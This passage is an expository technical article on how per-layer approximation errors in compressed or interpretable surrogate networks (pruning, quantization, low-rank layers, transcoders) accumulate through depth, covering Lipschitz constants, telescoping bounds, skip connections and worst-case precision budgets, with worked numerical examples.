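# How layerwise approximation errors compound through the depth of a neural network

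## Surrogates, layer errors and what a guarantee on every input must show

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list. People often want to replace a trained network with something simpler, such as a version small enough for a phone or one that a person can read. A common way to do this is to replace each layer with an approximation. Every approximation is slightly off, and its error passes through all the layers that follow. How much error can reach the output matters for model compression, neural network verification (proving properties of a network mathematically) and mechanistic interpretability (recovering the algorithm that a trained network has learned).

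### The network and its surrogate

A feed-forward network with $L$ layers is a composition of functions,

$$f = h_L \circ \cdots \circ h_2 \circ h_1,$$

where $h_1$ acts first. In their survey of the field, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, split each layer into a linear part and an activation function, which is a simple nonlinear step. With the common activation ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, a layer is $h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$ for a weight matrix $W$ and a fixed vector $b$. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also add each block's output back onto its input, but a block together with that addition still counts as one layer in the chain.

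A surrogate is a simpler network $g = \hat h_L \circ \cdots \circ \hat h_1$, built layer by layer and meant to compute nearly the same function as $f$. Some common kinds:

- A pruned surrogate sets some weights to zero or drops whole neurons.
- A low-rank surrogate replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones.
- A quantized surrogate stores each weight in fewer bits.
- A transcoder surrogate replaces each MLP block of a transformer (the part that processes every token's vector separately, through a hidden layer of neurons) with a wider block in which few hidden units are active at once.

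Transcoders are meant to make an MLP block easier to interpret, not smaller. A single neuron in an MLP block often responds to several unrelated things. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained wide blocks to imitate the MLP using hidden units, or features, that more often have a describable meaning. The training loss for an input $x$ is $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z(x)\|_1$. The first term is the squared error of the imitation, and the second penalizes the feature activations $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. The training inputs come from running the model on text, so the loss doesn't directly limit the error on other inputs.

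### Measuring size and stretch

A norm measures the size of a vector, so we need one to say how large an error is. The Euclidean norm $\|x\|_2$ is ordinary length, and the max norm $\|x\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute coordinate. The vector $(3,-4)$ has size 5 in the Euclidean norm and 4 in the max norm.

The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Take

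$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which sends $(1,1)$ to $(2,1)$. In the max norm the size goes from 1 to 2, and no vector fares worse, so the operator norm is 2. In the Euclidean norm the same vector stretches by about 1.58. The worst direction gives slightly more, about 1.62, which is the largest singular value of $W$. So the same matrix has two different operator norms, and a figure like "error 0.1" means little until someone names the norm.

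The Lipschitz constant extends this idea from matrices to functions. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(h) = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{\|h(x) - h(y)\|}{\|x - y\|},$$

where sup means the least upper limit. The constant is global if $x$ and $y$ range over all inputs, and local if they range only over some region. For the linear map $x \mapsto Wx$ both are just the operator norm. They come apart once a nonlinearity enters. The layer $h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, with the matrix above, has a global Euclidean constant of 1.62, because ReLU never moves two numbers further apart and does nothing at all where both coordinates of $Wx$ are positive. Now restrict the inputs to the box with $x_1$ between $-3$ and $-2$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. The first coordinate of $Wx$ is then always negative, ReLU erases it, the output is $(0, x_2)$, and the local constant is 1.

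Some functions have only a local Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues note that standard dot-product self-attention, the step by which a transformer moves information between tokens, has no finite global one, because its sensitivity can grow with the size of its inputs.

### Layer error, end-to-end error and average error

The layer error of layer $k$ is the largest difference between the original layer and its surrogate when both receive the same input from a stated region $X_k$:

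$$\delta_k = \sup_{x \in X_k} \|h_k(x) - \hat h_k(x)\|.$$

The end-to-end error compares the two whole networks over a set $X$ of inputs:

$$\varepsilon = \sup_{x \in X} \|f(x) - g(x)\|.$$

The formulas look alike, but in the second one the layers no longer see the same input. By layer 2 the surrogate is already working on its own slightly wrong numbers. If layer 1 is off by 0.01 and the rest of the network happens to stretch that particular difference by a factor of 100, the output is off by 1 even if every later layer of the surrogate is perfect. (The telescoping bound, which multiplies each layer error by the worst stretch after it and adds up the results, is the basic way to get from the $\delta_k$ to $\varepsilon$.)

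Verification researchers mostly study the network as a whole. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) consider someone who has validated a network, prunes it before deployment, and wants a proof that the pruned version behaves the same. Two networks are $\varepsilon$-equivalent on $X$ if their outputs differ by less than $\varepsilon$ for every input in $X$. They are top-1 equivalent if they always pick the same class, even if their numerical outputs differ.

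Interpretability researchers usually report an average over a dataset instead. Dunefsky and colleagues swap one transcoder into the model, run the model on a large body of text, and record how much the mean next-token prediction loss rises. This is a sensible measure of how well the transcoder imitates the part it replaces on similar text, but it barely limits the worst case. A mean error of 0.01 over a million inputs is compatible with an error of 10,000 on one of them, and the mean gives no limit for inputs outside the dataset.

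Even when both are averaged over inputs, the error at a layer can be a poor guide to the error at the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also write to the outputs of later layers, on an 18-layer language model. The largest reconstructed the MLP outputs with a normalized mean error of about 11.5%. When it replaced all the MLP blocks at once, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts. The team kept only prompts that the model got right with under 80% confidence, which are harder than usual, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The team names compounding across layers as one source of the gap, and the transcoders in the replaced model also receive activations unlike those in their training data.

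Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that reconstruction error at the layer and change in the model's output can rank surrogates in opposite order. They compared transcoders with a cruder surrogate, a pruned MLP that keeps only the most active neurons and passes the result through one trained linear map. Transcoders had the smaller reconstruction error, but the pruned MLP changed the model's output distribution less. Some of that advantage may come from the linear map, whose training objective included the output divergence. But extra terms that improved the pruned MLP's reconstruction did not improve its output, which suggests that much of the layer error can be irrelevant to the model's output.

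### Why a reader of weights needs every input

Suppose a researcher finds that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature on a particular prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues ask whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, and whether there are prompts where the Polish feature is active and the later one is not. Testing more prompts helps answer these questions, but it doesn't show what happens on the untested ones.

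Their answer is to read the connection from the weights. In a network of transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one, at the same token, is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of the vector it writes and the vector the later feature reads. The activation depends on the input, but the dot product is fixed once training ends, so a statement about the dot product holds on every input. However, that statement is about the transcoders, and the researcher wanted to know about the original model. A conclusion about the surrogate's output carries over to the original only if the end-to-end error is small on every input the conclusion covers. Small layer errors are not enough, since the conclusion is about the final output. A small average error is not enough either, because there can still be exceptions on inputs nobody checked.

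Researchers study weights partly because they are concerned about dependence on data. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) cites open questions about how sparse-feature methods depend on their dataset and behave outside it. Pearce and Dooms (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, changed the architecture to use MLP layers simple enough to analyze directly, and identified small language-model circuits from the weights alone. In the setting of *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a language model receives another network's weights as text and cannot run that network, so it has no dataset average to rely on.

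Requiring a guarantee to hold on every input may be too strict. Ameisen and colleagues found that features which never fire together on real text can have large weights between them. These connections have no effect in practice, so a worst case that includes them may describe a situation that never arises. Their remedy was to reweight each connection by how often the two features are active together in data. A guarantee of small end-to-end error would also cover only what the network computes, leaving partly open how it does so. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that a surrogate can match the behavior while replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

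### Which inputs "every input" means

A limit on the error usually cannot hold for every possible input vector. If a linear layer and its surrogate differ by 0.01 in a single weight, their outputs differ by 0.01 times one input coordinate, which exceeds any limit once that coordinate is large enough. A guarantee therefore has to specify the region of inputs it covers.

With a finite vocabulary, one natural choice is to cover every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied tiny transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running the model on all of them proves how accurate it is. This is infeasible for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, because the number of possible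 inputs has about 4,700 digits.

For continuous inputs, the regions are usually boxes or balls. A box sets a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate. *NeuroDiff* (2020), for example, is a tool that tries to prove $|f'(x) - f(x)| < \epsilon$ for every $x$ in a box, where $f'$ might be a compressed version of $f$. A ball contains every point within a fixed distance of one chosen input. Neither shape suits text well. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) take the vectors that represent a word's synonyms and include all the space between them in one region. That region covers every substitution, but it also contains many points that correspond to no word.

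A larger region makes the claim stronger but usually increases the worst-case error. A region also has to be chosen for each layer inside the network, because the error of layer $k$ covers only inputs in $X_k$. If the earlier layers can produce an input to layer $k$ outside $X_k$, the argument for the whole network fails at that layer. This is one reason why certificates for single transcoders do not yet amount to a certificate for a whole language model.

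### Sound bounds and vacuous bounds

Finding the exact worst case is hard in a formal sense. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding top-1 equivalence of two ReLU networks is coNP-complete, as earlier work had shown for $\varepsilon$-equivalence, which means that no method is fast on all instances unless P equals NP. Verifiers therefore mostly settle for an upper bound. A bound is sound if it is never smaller than the true worst case. Searching for bad inputs gives information from the other side: if a search turns up an input where the networks differ by 0.3, the end-to-end error is at least 0.3. (*SimCert* (2026) takes a middle course, certifying that a compressed network behaves like the original with a stated probability.)

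Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since "the error is at most a trillion" may well be sound. A sound bound is vacuous if it rules out nothing new.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with guarantees on accuracy, where a sound bound never exceeds the true value. No proof is needed to show that accuracy is at least zero. Their 151 models had an average accuracy of 99.92%. Some of their shorter proofs replaced part of the model with a low-rank approximation and assumed the worst case for the approximation error. When they estimated that error from singular values alone, the guaranteed accuracy averaged about 0.00034%, or about 57 correct answers out of 16.8 million. This bound rules out only accuracies far below that of random guessing, and Gross and colleagues count bounds near 0% as vacuous.

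The other standard case involves logits, the scores that a network assigns to the possible answers before it picks the highest. Suppose the original gives its top answer 12 and the runner-up 9, and a sound bound guarantees that each of the surrogate's logits is within 5 of the original's. The surrogate's scores could then be 7 and 14, so the bound cannot show that the two networks agree on the answer. To show that, it would have to be below 1.5, half the gap, because the two scores can move toward each other. The bound of 5 still limits the error in each logit, so whether it is vacuous depends on what it is being used to show.

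A vacuous bound is still true, but it is not evidence that the surrogate is bad. In the example with the logits, the real difference might be 0.01 everywhere. Gross and colleagues demonstrated this directly. They guaranteed an average accuracy of 63% for the same models, using proofs of the same family with a sharper estimate of the leftover and about the same amount of computation. Showing that a surrogate is bad requires finding an input on which it goes wrong.

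## How layer errors add up to an output error

Suppose we know every layer error $\delta_k$ and want an upper bound on the end-to-end error $\varepsilon$. The standard approach is to replace the layers one at a time, because the later layers of the two networks receive different inputs.

### Replacing one layer at a time

Start with the original network $f$. Replace layer 1 with its surrogate and keep the rest. Then replace layer 2 as well, and carry on until the network is $g$. After $k$ replacements the mixed network is

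$$H_k = h_L \circ \cdots \circ h_{k+1} \circ \hat h_k \circ \cdots \circ \hat h_1,$$

with $H_0 = f$ and $H_L = g$.

The networks $H_{k-1}$ and $H_k$ differ only at layer $k$. Given an input $x$, both run the same $k-1$ surrogate layers and reach the same state $\hat a_{k-1}$ (a state is the vector that one layer hands to the next). One network then applies $h_k$ and the other $\hat h_k$. Here the two layers do receive the same input, so their outputs differ by at most $\delta_k$. After that, both networks run the original layers $h_{k+1}, \ldots, h_L$. These stretch the difference by at most $D_k$, the downstream Lipschitz constant, which treats all the layers after $k$ as one function. So

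$$\|H_{k-1}(x) - H_k(x)\| \le D_k\,\delta_k,$$

where $D_L = 1$ because nothing follows the last layer.

The whole change from $f$ to $g$ is the sum of these $L$ small changes:

$$f(x) - g(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big(H_{k-1}(x) - H_k(x)\big).$$

Everything in the middle cancels, and the sum collapses like a folding telescope. By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, which gives the telescoping bound:

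$$\varepsilon \le \sum_{k=1}^{L} D_k\,\delta_k.$$

Numerical analysts use the same argument for step-by-step solvers of differential equations, and people who compress networks have repeatedly rederived it. *Compile the Table* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this chain of mixed networks for a transformer that makes predictions about table rows from a compressed record of labeled example rows. *A Deep Risk Estimator for Known Operator Learning* (2026) applies the argument to a network that reconstructs CT scans, in which some layers are known mathematical operators and others are learned. A known layer has no layer error, so it adds no term to the sum, though it can still amplify errors from earlier layers.

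### The recursion

Finding $D_k$ means finding the Lipschitz constant of a deep network, which is hard. The usual fallback is to bound it by the product of the individual layers' constants. If $\lambda_j$ is the Lipschitz constant of layer $j$, then $D_k \le \lambda_{k+1} \cdots \lambda_L$.

A recursion leads to the same place more directly. Let $a_k$ and $\hat a_k$ be the states of the original and the surrogate after layer $k$, and let $e_k = \|a_k - \hat a_k\|$. Adding and subtracting $h_k(\hat a_{k-1})$ gives

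$$e_k \le \|h_k(a_{k-1}) - h_k(\hat a_{k-1})\| + \|h_k(\hat a_{k-1}) - \hat h_k(\hat a_{k-1})\| \le \lambda_k e_{k-1} + \delta_k.$$

Each layer stretches the error that it inherits and then adds its own. Both networks start from the same input, so $e_0 = 0$, and unrolling the recursion gives

$$e_L \le \sum_{k=1}^{L} \delta_k \prod_{j=k+1}^{L} \lambda_j.$$

For example, suppose three layers have errors 0.1, 0.02 and 0.3, layer 2 stretches the error in its input by at most a factor of 3, and layer 3 by at most 0.5. The total error is at most 0.1 after layer 1, $3 \times 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.32$ after layer 2, and $0.5 \times 0.32 + 0.3 = 0.46$ after layer 3. Layer 1's constant doesn't matter because its input has no error. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression* (2025) gets the same sum, with one constant shared by all layers, for a method that compresses the states instead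 of the weights.

If every layer has the same error $\delta$ and the same constant $\lambda$, the sum is $\delta\,(\lambda^L - 1)/(\lambda - 1)$, or just $L\delta$ when $\lambda = 1$. With a layer error of 0.01:

| Stretch per layer $\lambda$ | Bound, 12 layers | Bound, 24 layers | First layer's share of the 12-layer bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 8% |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 13% |
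| 2 | 41 | about 168,000 | 50% |

With $\lambda = 0.9$, errors from earlier layers shrink at each layer, and the bound stays below 0.1 at any depth. With $\lambda = 1$, the layer errors add up without shrinking or growing. With $\lambda$ above 1, the bound grows exponentially with depth, although at 1.1 it takes many layers to become a problem.

The last column helps in deciding which layers to approximate most accurately. When layers stretch their inputs, an error made near the start of the network can grow more because it passes through more layers. *A Deep State-Space Model Compression Method using Upper Bound on Output Error* (2025) derives a bound with the same asymmetry for networks built from linear dynamical systems. According to the paper, the bound can be conservative, but choosing the reduced layers to make it small still produced a reduced model with a small output error. A bound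 can therefore help guide compression even when it is too loose to guarantee that the error is small.

### Skip connections

A transformer block, with its input added back, computes $h_k(x) = x + r_k(x)$, where people call $r_k$ the branch and the plain $x$ the skip connection. The skip connection is exact in the surrogate too. It therefore drops out of the layer error, which is just the error of the branch. But the skip connection also carries the old error forward unchanged, and the branch can add up to $K_k$ times that error on top, where $K_k$ is the branch's Lipschitz constant. The recursion becomes

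$$e_k \le (1 + K_k)\,e_{k-1} + \delta_k.$$

*Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (Xu, 2026) proves a bound of this form for quantized transformers, in which each block's error is multiplied by the product of the later factors $1 + K_m$.

Skip connections don't keep errors under control by themselves, although they do keep signals and gradients from dying out in deep networks. A branch with $K_k = 1$ gives a factor of 2, and 12 such blocks give the bound of 41 again. The factor $1 + K_k$ can never be below 1, so this form of the bound can't show that errors shrink as they pass through a residual network, even when they do. For example, a block with the branch $r(x) = -0.5x$ halves its input and any error in it, but the formula gives a factor of 1.5. Computing the Lipschitz constant of the whole block would give a better bound here.

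Skip connections allow the branches to be small. The product of the factors is at most $e^{K_1 + \cdots + K_L}$, which depends only on the sum of the branch constants. If each branch has constant $1/L$, the product stays below 2.72 at any depth. The architecture doesn't guarantee that a trained model's branch constants are this small.

### Whose states, and whose later layers

The derivation above replaced the layers from front to back. Going from back to front works equally well but gives a different bound. When it's layer $k$'s turn, the layers before it are still the original ones and the layers after it are already surrogates. The two versions are

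$$\varepsilon \le \sup_x \sum_{k} \mathrm{Lip}(h_L \circ \cdots \circ h_{k+1})\; \|h_k(\hat a_{k-1}) - \hat h_k(\hat a_{k-1})\|,$$

$$\varepsilon \le \sup_x \sum_{k} \mathrm{Lip}(\hat h_L \circ \cdots \circ \hat h_{k+1})\; \|h_k(a_{k-1}) - \hat h_k(a_{k-1})\|.$$

If we replace the original's layers with the surrogate's from front to back, we measure each layer's error on the surrogate's states, and the original's later layers amplify it. If we replace them from back to front, we measure each error on the original's states, and the surrogate's later layers amplify it. Other orders are possible. *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compresses layers one after another and, at each step, uses the current network's downstream constant.

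The two versions are easy to mix up, and combining the original's states from one with the original's Lipschitz constants from the other is not valid in general. Both are convenient because anyone can collect the states by running the trained model once, and the Lipschitz constants have to be computed only once, however many surrogates one tries. Xu keeps to one version, using the original's states with the quantized later blocks, and Zhao and colleagues keep to the other, using the compressed network's states with the original later blocks.

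The back-to-front version needs Lipschitz constants for the surrogate, so it gives no finite bound when the surrogate has jumps. For example, a surrogate layer that rounds its activations is a step function. An arbitrarily small change in its input can make its output jump, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The same is true of a surrogate whose features jump when they switch on. The front-to-back version still applies in these cases, because it only needs Lipschitz constants for the original network.

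### The region premise

The bounds so far assume that the states reaching layer $k$ stay in its region $X_k$, though people often leave this premise unstated. In the front-to-back version, those states are the surrogate's, so it isn't enough for the original's states to stay in $X_k$.

Ignoring this can make the error bound far too small. Suppose the original network has two layers that both return their input unchanged, and its inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The first surrogate layer adds 0.01. The second computes $x + 1000\max(0, x - 1)$, which matches the original layer between 0 and 1. On that interval the layer errors are 0.01 and 0, and the original layers have Lipschitz constant 1, so the bound seems to be 0.01. But for the input 1, the first surrogate layer outputs 1.01 and the second outputs 11.01 instead of 1, so the true error is 10.01.

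The back-to-front version reveals the problem. It measures the second layer's error on the original network's states, where that error is 0, but it multiplies the first layer's error by the second surrogate's constant of 1,001, which gives exactly 10.01.

With global Lipschitz constants, the back-to-front version needs nothing from the premise beyond the layer errors on the original's states. But some common layers have no global Lipschitz constant, and then the premise is needed, because a local constant limits the distance between a layer's outputs for two states only if both states lie in the region where the constant holds.

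A layer's Lipschitz constant can depend on the range of its inputs. The simplest examples are bilinear layers, such as the ones Pearce and Dooms used to read circuits from weights. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input, coordinate by coordinate. With a single number as input, the simplest one is $h(x) = x^2$. Since $|x^2 - y^2| = |x + y|\,|x - y|$, its Lipschitz constant is $2R$ for inputs between $-R$ and $R$, and no finite constant works for all inputs.

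A stack of 12 of these layers that starts from $x = 1$ has state 1 at every layer. Suppose each surrogate layer computes $x^2 + 0.01$, which is off by exactly 0.01 on every input. The surrogate's states are then 1.01, 1.03, 1.07, 1.16, 1.35, 1.83, 3.36, 11.3, 128, about 16,000, and so on, and the final error is about $7 \times 10^{16}$. The table's bound of 41 doesn't apply because it assumes a Lipschitz constant of 2. That constant is valid on the interval from 0 to 1, which contains all the original's states, but the surrogate's states are above 1 from the first layer on.

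Dot-product attention also lacks a global constant, and a small example shows how fast its sensitivity grows. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average, where the weights depend on dot products between tokens. Take three tokens whose vectors are single numbers $t$, $R$ and $-R$, with no learned weights. The first token's new value is

$$\frac{t\,e^{t^2} + R\,e^{tR} - R\,e^{-tR}}{e^{t^2} + e^{tR} + e^{-tR}}.$$

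At $t = 0$ all three weights are equal and the value is 0. The slope there is $(1 + 2R^2)/3$, so it grows with the square of the tokens' size, from 67 at $R = 10$ to 6,667 at $R = 100$.

Xu's theorem assumes that every quantized block has a Lipschitz constant but doesn't specify the region where the constant holds. A block that contains a bilinear layer or attention acting on states of unlimited size can have a Lipschitz constant only on a bounded region. Anyone applying the theorem to such a block therefore has to specify the region and show that both networks' states stay in it.

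#### Making sure the states stay inside

The most direct method is to prove the error bound and the region premise together. Suppose $X_k$ contains every state that the original can send to layer $k$, plus a margin of $m$ in every direction. If $e_{k-1} \le m$, the surrogate's state is in $X_k$, so the error and the constant for layer $k$ both apply and give a bound on $e_k$. If that bound is also at most $m$, the same argument applies to the next layer.

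This works as long as the accumulated error fits inside the margin. With $\lambda = 2$, $\delta = 0.01$ and a margin of 1, the limit on the error is 0.63 after layer 6 and 1.27 after layer 7. Nothing then guarantees that the input to layer 8 is in its region, and the proof stops there. A wider margin may help, but it can also raise both the layer errors and the Lipschitz constants, which makes the accumulated error larger. For the squaring layers no margin would have been enough to reach layer 12 with a useful bound. (The other part of the job, finding a region that contains all the original's states, often uses boxes of possible values, which bring problems of their own.)

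Another option is to build the limit into the network. The state-space paper's bound on the output error assumes that the inputs to each layer stay below a fixed size in both the original and the reduced model. The paper justifies this assumption by noting that a normalization step rescales each block's output. Normalization before attention similarly keeps attention's inputs bounded whatever the surrogate does earlier, so normalization and attention together have a global Lipschitz constant. But that constant can be large, because normalization magnifies small vectors. Layer normalization adds a small number to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, then divides by the square root of the result. If that number is $10^{-5}$, a common choice, the slope can reach about 316.

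*Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) clips the compressed network's states instead. If each layer stretches its input by a factor of at most $\sigma$, the activation function never lengthens a vector, and the network's input has length at most 1, then the original network's state after layer $k$ has length at most $\sigma^k$. Clipping moves any compressed-network state outside the ball of radius $\sigma^k$ to the nearest point in the ball. This never increases its distance to the original network's state, which is already in the ball. However, the guarantee applies to the clipped network, and the balls grow exponentially with depth when $\sigma$ is above 1.

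Measuring layer errors on data doesn't guarantee that the premise holds. Zhao and colleagues derive a limit on each block's error from the errors of its attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own weighted average. They require this limit to hold at every state the compressed network reaches, and they note that a head's mean squared error on the calibration data is not such a limit.

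### From weight errors to layer errors

In pruning, quantization and low-rank compression, the change in the weights is known directly. If a ReLU layer's matrix changes from $W_k$ to $\hat W_k = W_k + \Delta W_k$ and its bias stays the same, the layer's output at a state $a$ changes by at most $\|\Delta W_k\|\,\|a\|$. For a low-rank surrogate that keeps the largest singular values, $\|\Delta W_k\|$ in the Euclidean norm is the largest singular value that the surrogate drops.

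This still leaves the size of the state. In a network without biases, earlier layers can stretch an input of length $R$ to at most $\|W_{k-1}\| \cdots \|W_1\|\,R$. Putting this into the back-to-front version gives

$$\varepsilon \le R \sum_{k=1}^{L} \Big(\prod_{j>k} \|\hat W_j\|\Big)\, \|\Delta W_k\|\, \Big(\prod_{j<k} \|W_j\|\Big).$$

Now every term contains a factor for every layer. Suppose that each matrix changes by at most a fraction $\rho$ of its own norm. The sum is then at most

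$$\big((1+\rho)^L - 1\big)\, \|W_1\| \cdots \|W_L\|\, R.$$

For small $\rho$, all the layers contribute about equally to the output error. Many later layers can stretch an early weight error, but a late one acts on a state that earlier layers may already have stretched. The table shows that errors in early layers matter most when all layer errors have the same absolute size. Quantizing every layer with the same relative precision, however, tends to produce larger absolute errors where the activations are larger.

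With $\rho = 0.01$ and 12 layers, the first factor is 0.127. If every matrix has norm 1, the output error is at most 0.127 times the input size, which may well be a useful bound. If every matrix has norm 2, the same 1% changes give a bound of about 519 times the input size. *BALF* (2025), which presents a method for compressing networks with low-rank layers, gives a bound of this type but describes it as informative rather than practical, mainly because the product of norms makes it looser as the network gets deeper.

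### How much precision each layer needs

The bound also runs in reverse. Given a target $\varepsilon$ for the output, one can ask how accurate each layer has to be. The simplest answer gives every layer an equal share of the error, so that

$$\delta_k \le \frac{\varepsilon}{L\,D_k}.$$

If 12 layers each stretch by a factor of 2 and share an output error target of 0.12 equally, the last layer may be off by 0.01 but the first by only about 0.000005. If one extra bit per weight halves a layer's error, the first layer needs 11 more bits per weight than the last. Equal shares use the fewest total bits when all the layers have the same number of weights. The total then falls as the product of the layer errors rises, and for a fixed sum of the terms $D_k\delta_k$ that product is largest when the terms are equal.

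Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, worked out a budget for individual weights. They wanted to know how large a random network must be for someone to find a close copy of any given target network inside it just by deleting weights. For this they needed to know how closely each weight has to match. For ReLU networks with $L$ layers and at most $n$ neurons per layer, their answer is that an error of

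$$\varepsilon_w \le \frac{\varepsilon}{e\,L\,n^{3/2}\,F\,\prod_{i} \max(1, \|\hat W_i\|)}$$

in every weight keeps the output within $\varepsilon$, where $F$ is the largest activation in the target network. The power $3/2$ has two parts. Changing every entry of an $n \times n$ matrix by $\varepsilon_w$ can change its operator norm by $n\varepsilon_w$, and a state with $n$ coordinates of size $F$ has length $\sqrt{n}\,F$. (The constant $e \approx 2.72$ comes from a general lemma about recursions, and unrolling the sum directly avoids it.)

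If the weights lie between $-1$ and 1, the norm of a matrix can be as large as $n$. Assuming that activations stay below 1, Orseau and colleagues get a worst-case budget of

$$\varepsilon_w \le \frac{\varepsilon}{e\,L\,n^{3/2 + L}},$$

with the width raised to the power of the depth. For 10 layers of 100 neurons and a target of 0.01, each weight must be accurate to about $4 \times 10^{-27}$, or 88 binary digits after the point. If instead every matrix has norm at most 1, the budget is about $4 \times 10^{-7}$, or 22 binary digits. Almost the whole difference comes from the assumption about norms.

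The assumption about activations also matters. Orseau and colleagues note that activations in a ReLU network could grow like $n^L$ for such weights, which would add a second exponential factor to the budget. They expect the largest activation over the inputs of interest to be a small constant in most cases. That is plausible for typical networks, but anyone proving a result for a particular network would have to check it.

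*Most Activation Functions Can Win the Lottery Without Excessive Depth* (Burkholz, 2022) sets a separate error limit for each layer. The allowed error in a weight of layer $k$ depends on the size of the activations entering that layer and on the norms of the later matrices only. The lemma takes these norms from the original network and adds $\varepsilon/L$ to each, because the surrogate's matrices may have slightly larger norms.

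If the error allowed in each layer shrinks exponentially with depth, the number of bits needed per weight grows only linearly with depth. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks*, use this to encode a wide network inside a narrow one. They estimate that on the order of $L \log(nAB/\varepsilon)$ bits per weight are enough, where $A$ bounds the inputs and $B$ bounds the weights.

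No argument can remove the factor $L$ for all networks at once. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2022), in *Approximation speed of quantized vs. unquantized ReLU neural networks and beyond*, study all ReLU networks of a given shape whose weight matrices and biases have norm at most $r$, and round every weight down to a grid. To keep the output error below $\varepsilon$ for every one of these networks, the grid spacing has to be at most a constant times $\varepsilon/r^{L-1}$. For $r = 2$, each additional layer therefore requires at least one more bit for every weight in the network. They also prove that a spacing proportional to $\varepsilon/(L^2(2r)^{L-1})$ is enough, which for $r = 2$ needs a little over two more bits per weight for each additional layer.

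These requirements protect against the worst network in the class. Gonon and colleagues attribute the exponential to networks whose Lipschitz constant is actually $r^L$, and expect better bounds under stronger assumptions. Trained networks seem to be far from this worst case, at least on ordinary inputs, since Xu describes 3 or 4 bits per weight as standard for running large language models.

### Networks that attain the bound

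Although the proof uses the triangle inequality at every step, a more careful proof can't give a smaller bound from the same numbers, as a very simple network shows.

The output error equals the telescoping bound when every layer of the original multiplies a single number by $\lambda > 0$ and every surrogate layer does the same and then adds $\delta$. The layer error is exactly $\delta$ on every input, so the region premise holds. After each layer, the accumulated error is $\lambda$ times the previous error plus $\delta$, so the recursion holds with equality. With 12 layers, $\lambda = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the two outputs differ by 40.95 for every input. Adding ReLU changes nothing as long as the inputs are positive.

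The same thing happens in wide layers if their directions line up. If $W_k = \lambda\,u_k u_{k-1}^\top$ for unit vectors $u_0, \ldots, u_L$, then layer $k$ maps $u_{k-1}$ to $\lambda u_k$ and everything perpendicular to $u_{k-1}$ to zero. If each surrogate layer adds $\delta u_k$, every error points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. The bound for weight errors is attainable too, because if each surrogate layer multiplies by $(1+\rho)\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$, the outputs differ by $\big((1+\rho)^L - 1\big)\lambda^L |x|$, which equals the bound.

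Any sound formula that uses only the layer errors and the layers' Lipschitz constants must therefore give at least the telescoping sum, because the sum is the true error for some network with those values. In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) make a similar claim for networks whose neurons compute imprecisely. They call their bound, which uses the number of neurons in each layer times the largest weight, tight. Their argument requires all the errors to act in the same direction and all the relevant weights to equal the maximum. Even then, their networks can only approach the bound, because the sigmoid activation reaches its steepest slope at a single point. Their bound is also coarser for a typical network. For example, a neuron with incoming weights 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 contributes a factor of 4 to their formula, although it can amplify errors of equal size by at most 1.3.

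A trained network's output error may be far below the bound. In the chain of single numbers, letting the added errors alternate in sign reduces the output error from 40.95 to 13.65 for $\lambda = 2$, and to zero for $\lambda = 1$, without changing the size of any layer error or any Lipschitz constant. The output error can be much smaller still if the layers' most stretched directions don't line up. But a proof can account for these effects only if it uses more information about the layers than their error sizes and Lipschitz constants.

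## Why multiplying layer norms overstates the amplification

The product bound is the usual substitute for the downstream Lipschitz constants in the telescoping bound. For a ReLU network in the Euclidean norm, Luo and colleagues give it as $\|W_L\| \cdots \|W_1\|$. It always holds, but it can be exact only if the directions that the layers stretch most line up.

Take two layers with the matrices

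$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the first layer stretches the first coordinate by a factor of 10 and shrinks the second by a factor of 10, and the second layer does the reverse. Both matrices have norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But $W_2W_1$ is the identity, so the actual amplification is 1. Putting a ReLU after each layer changes neither the bound nor the actual amplification.

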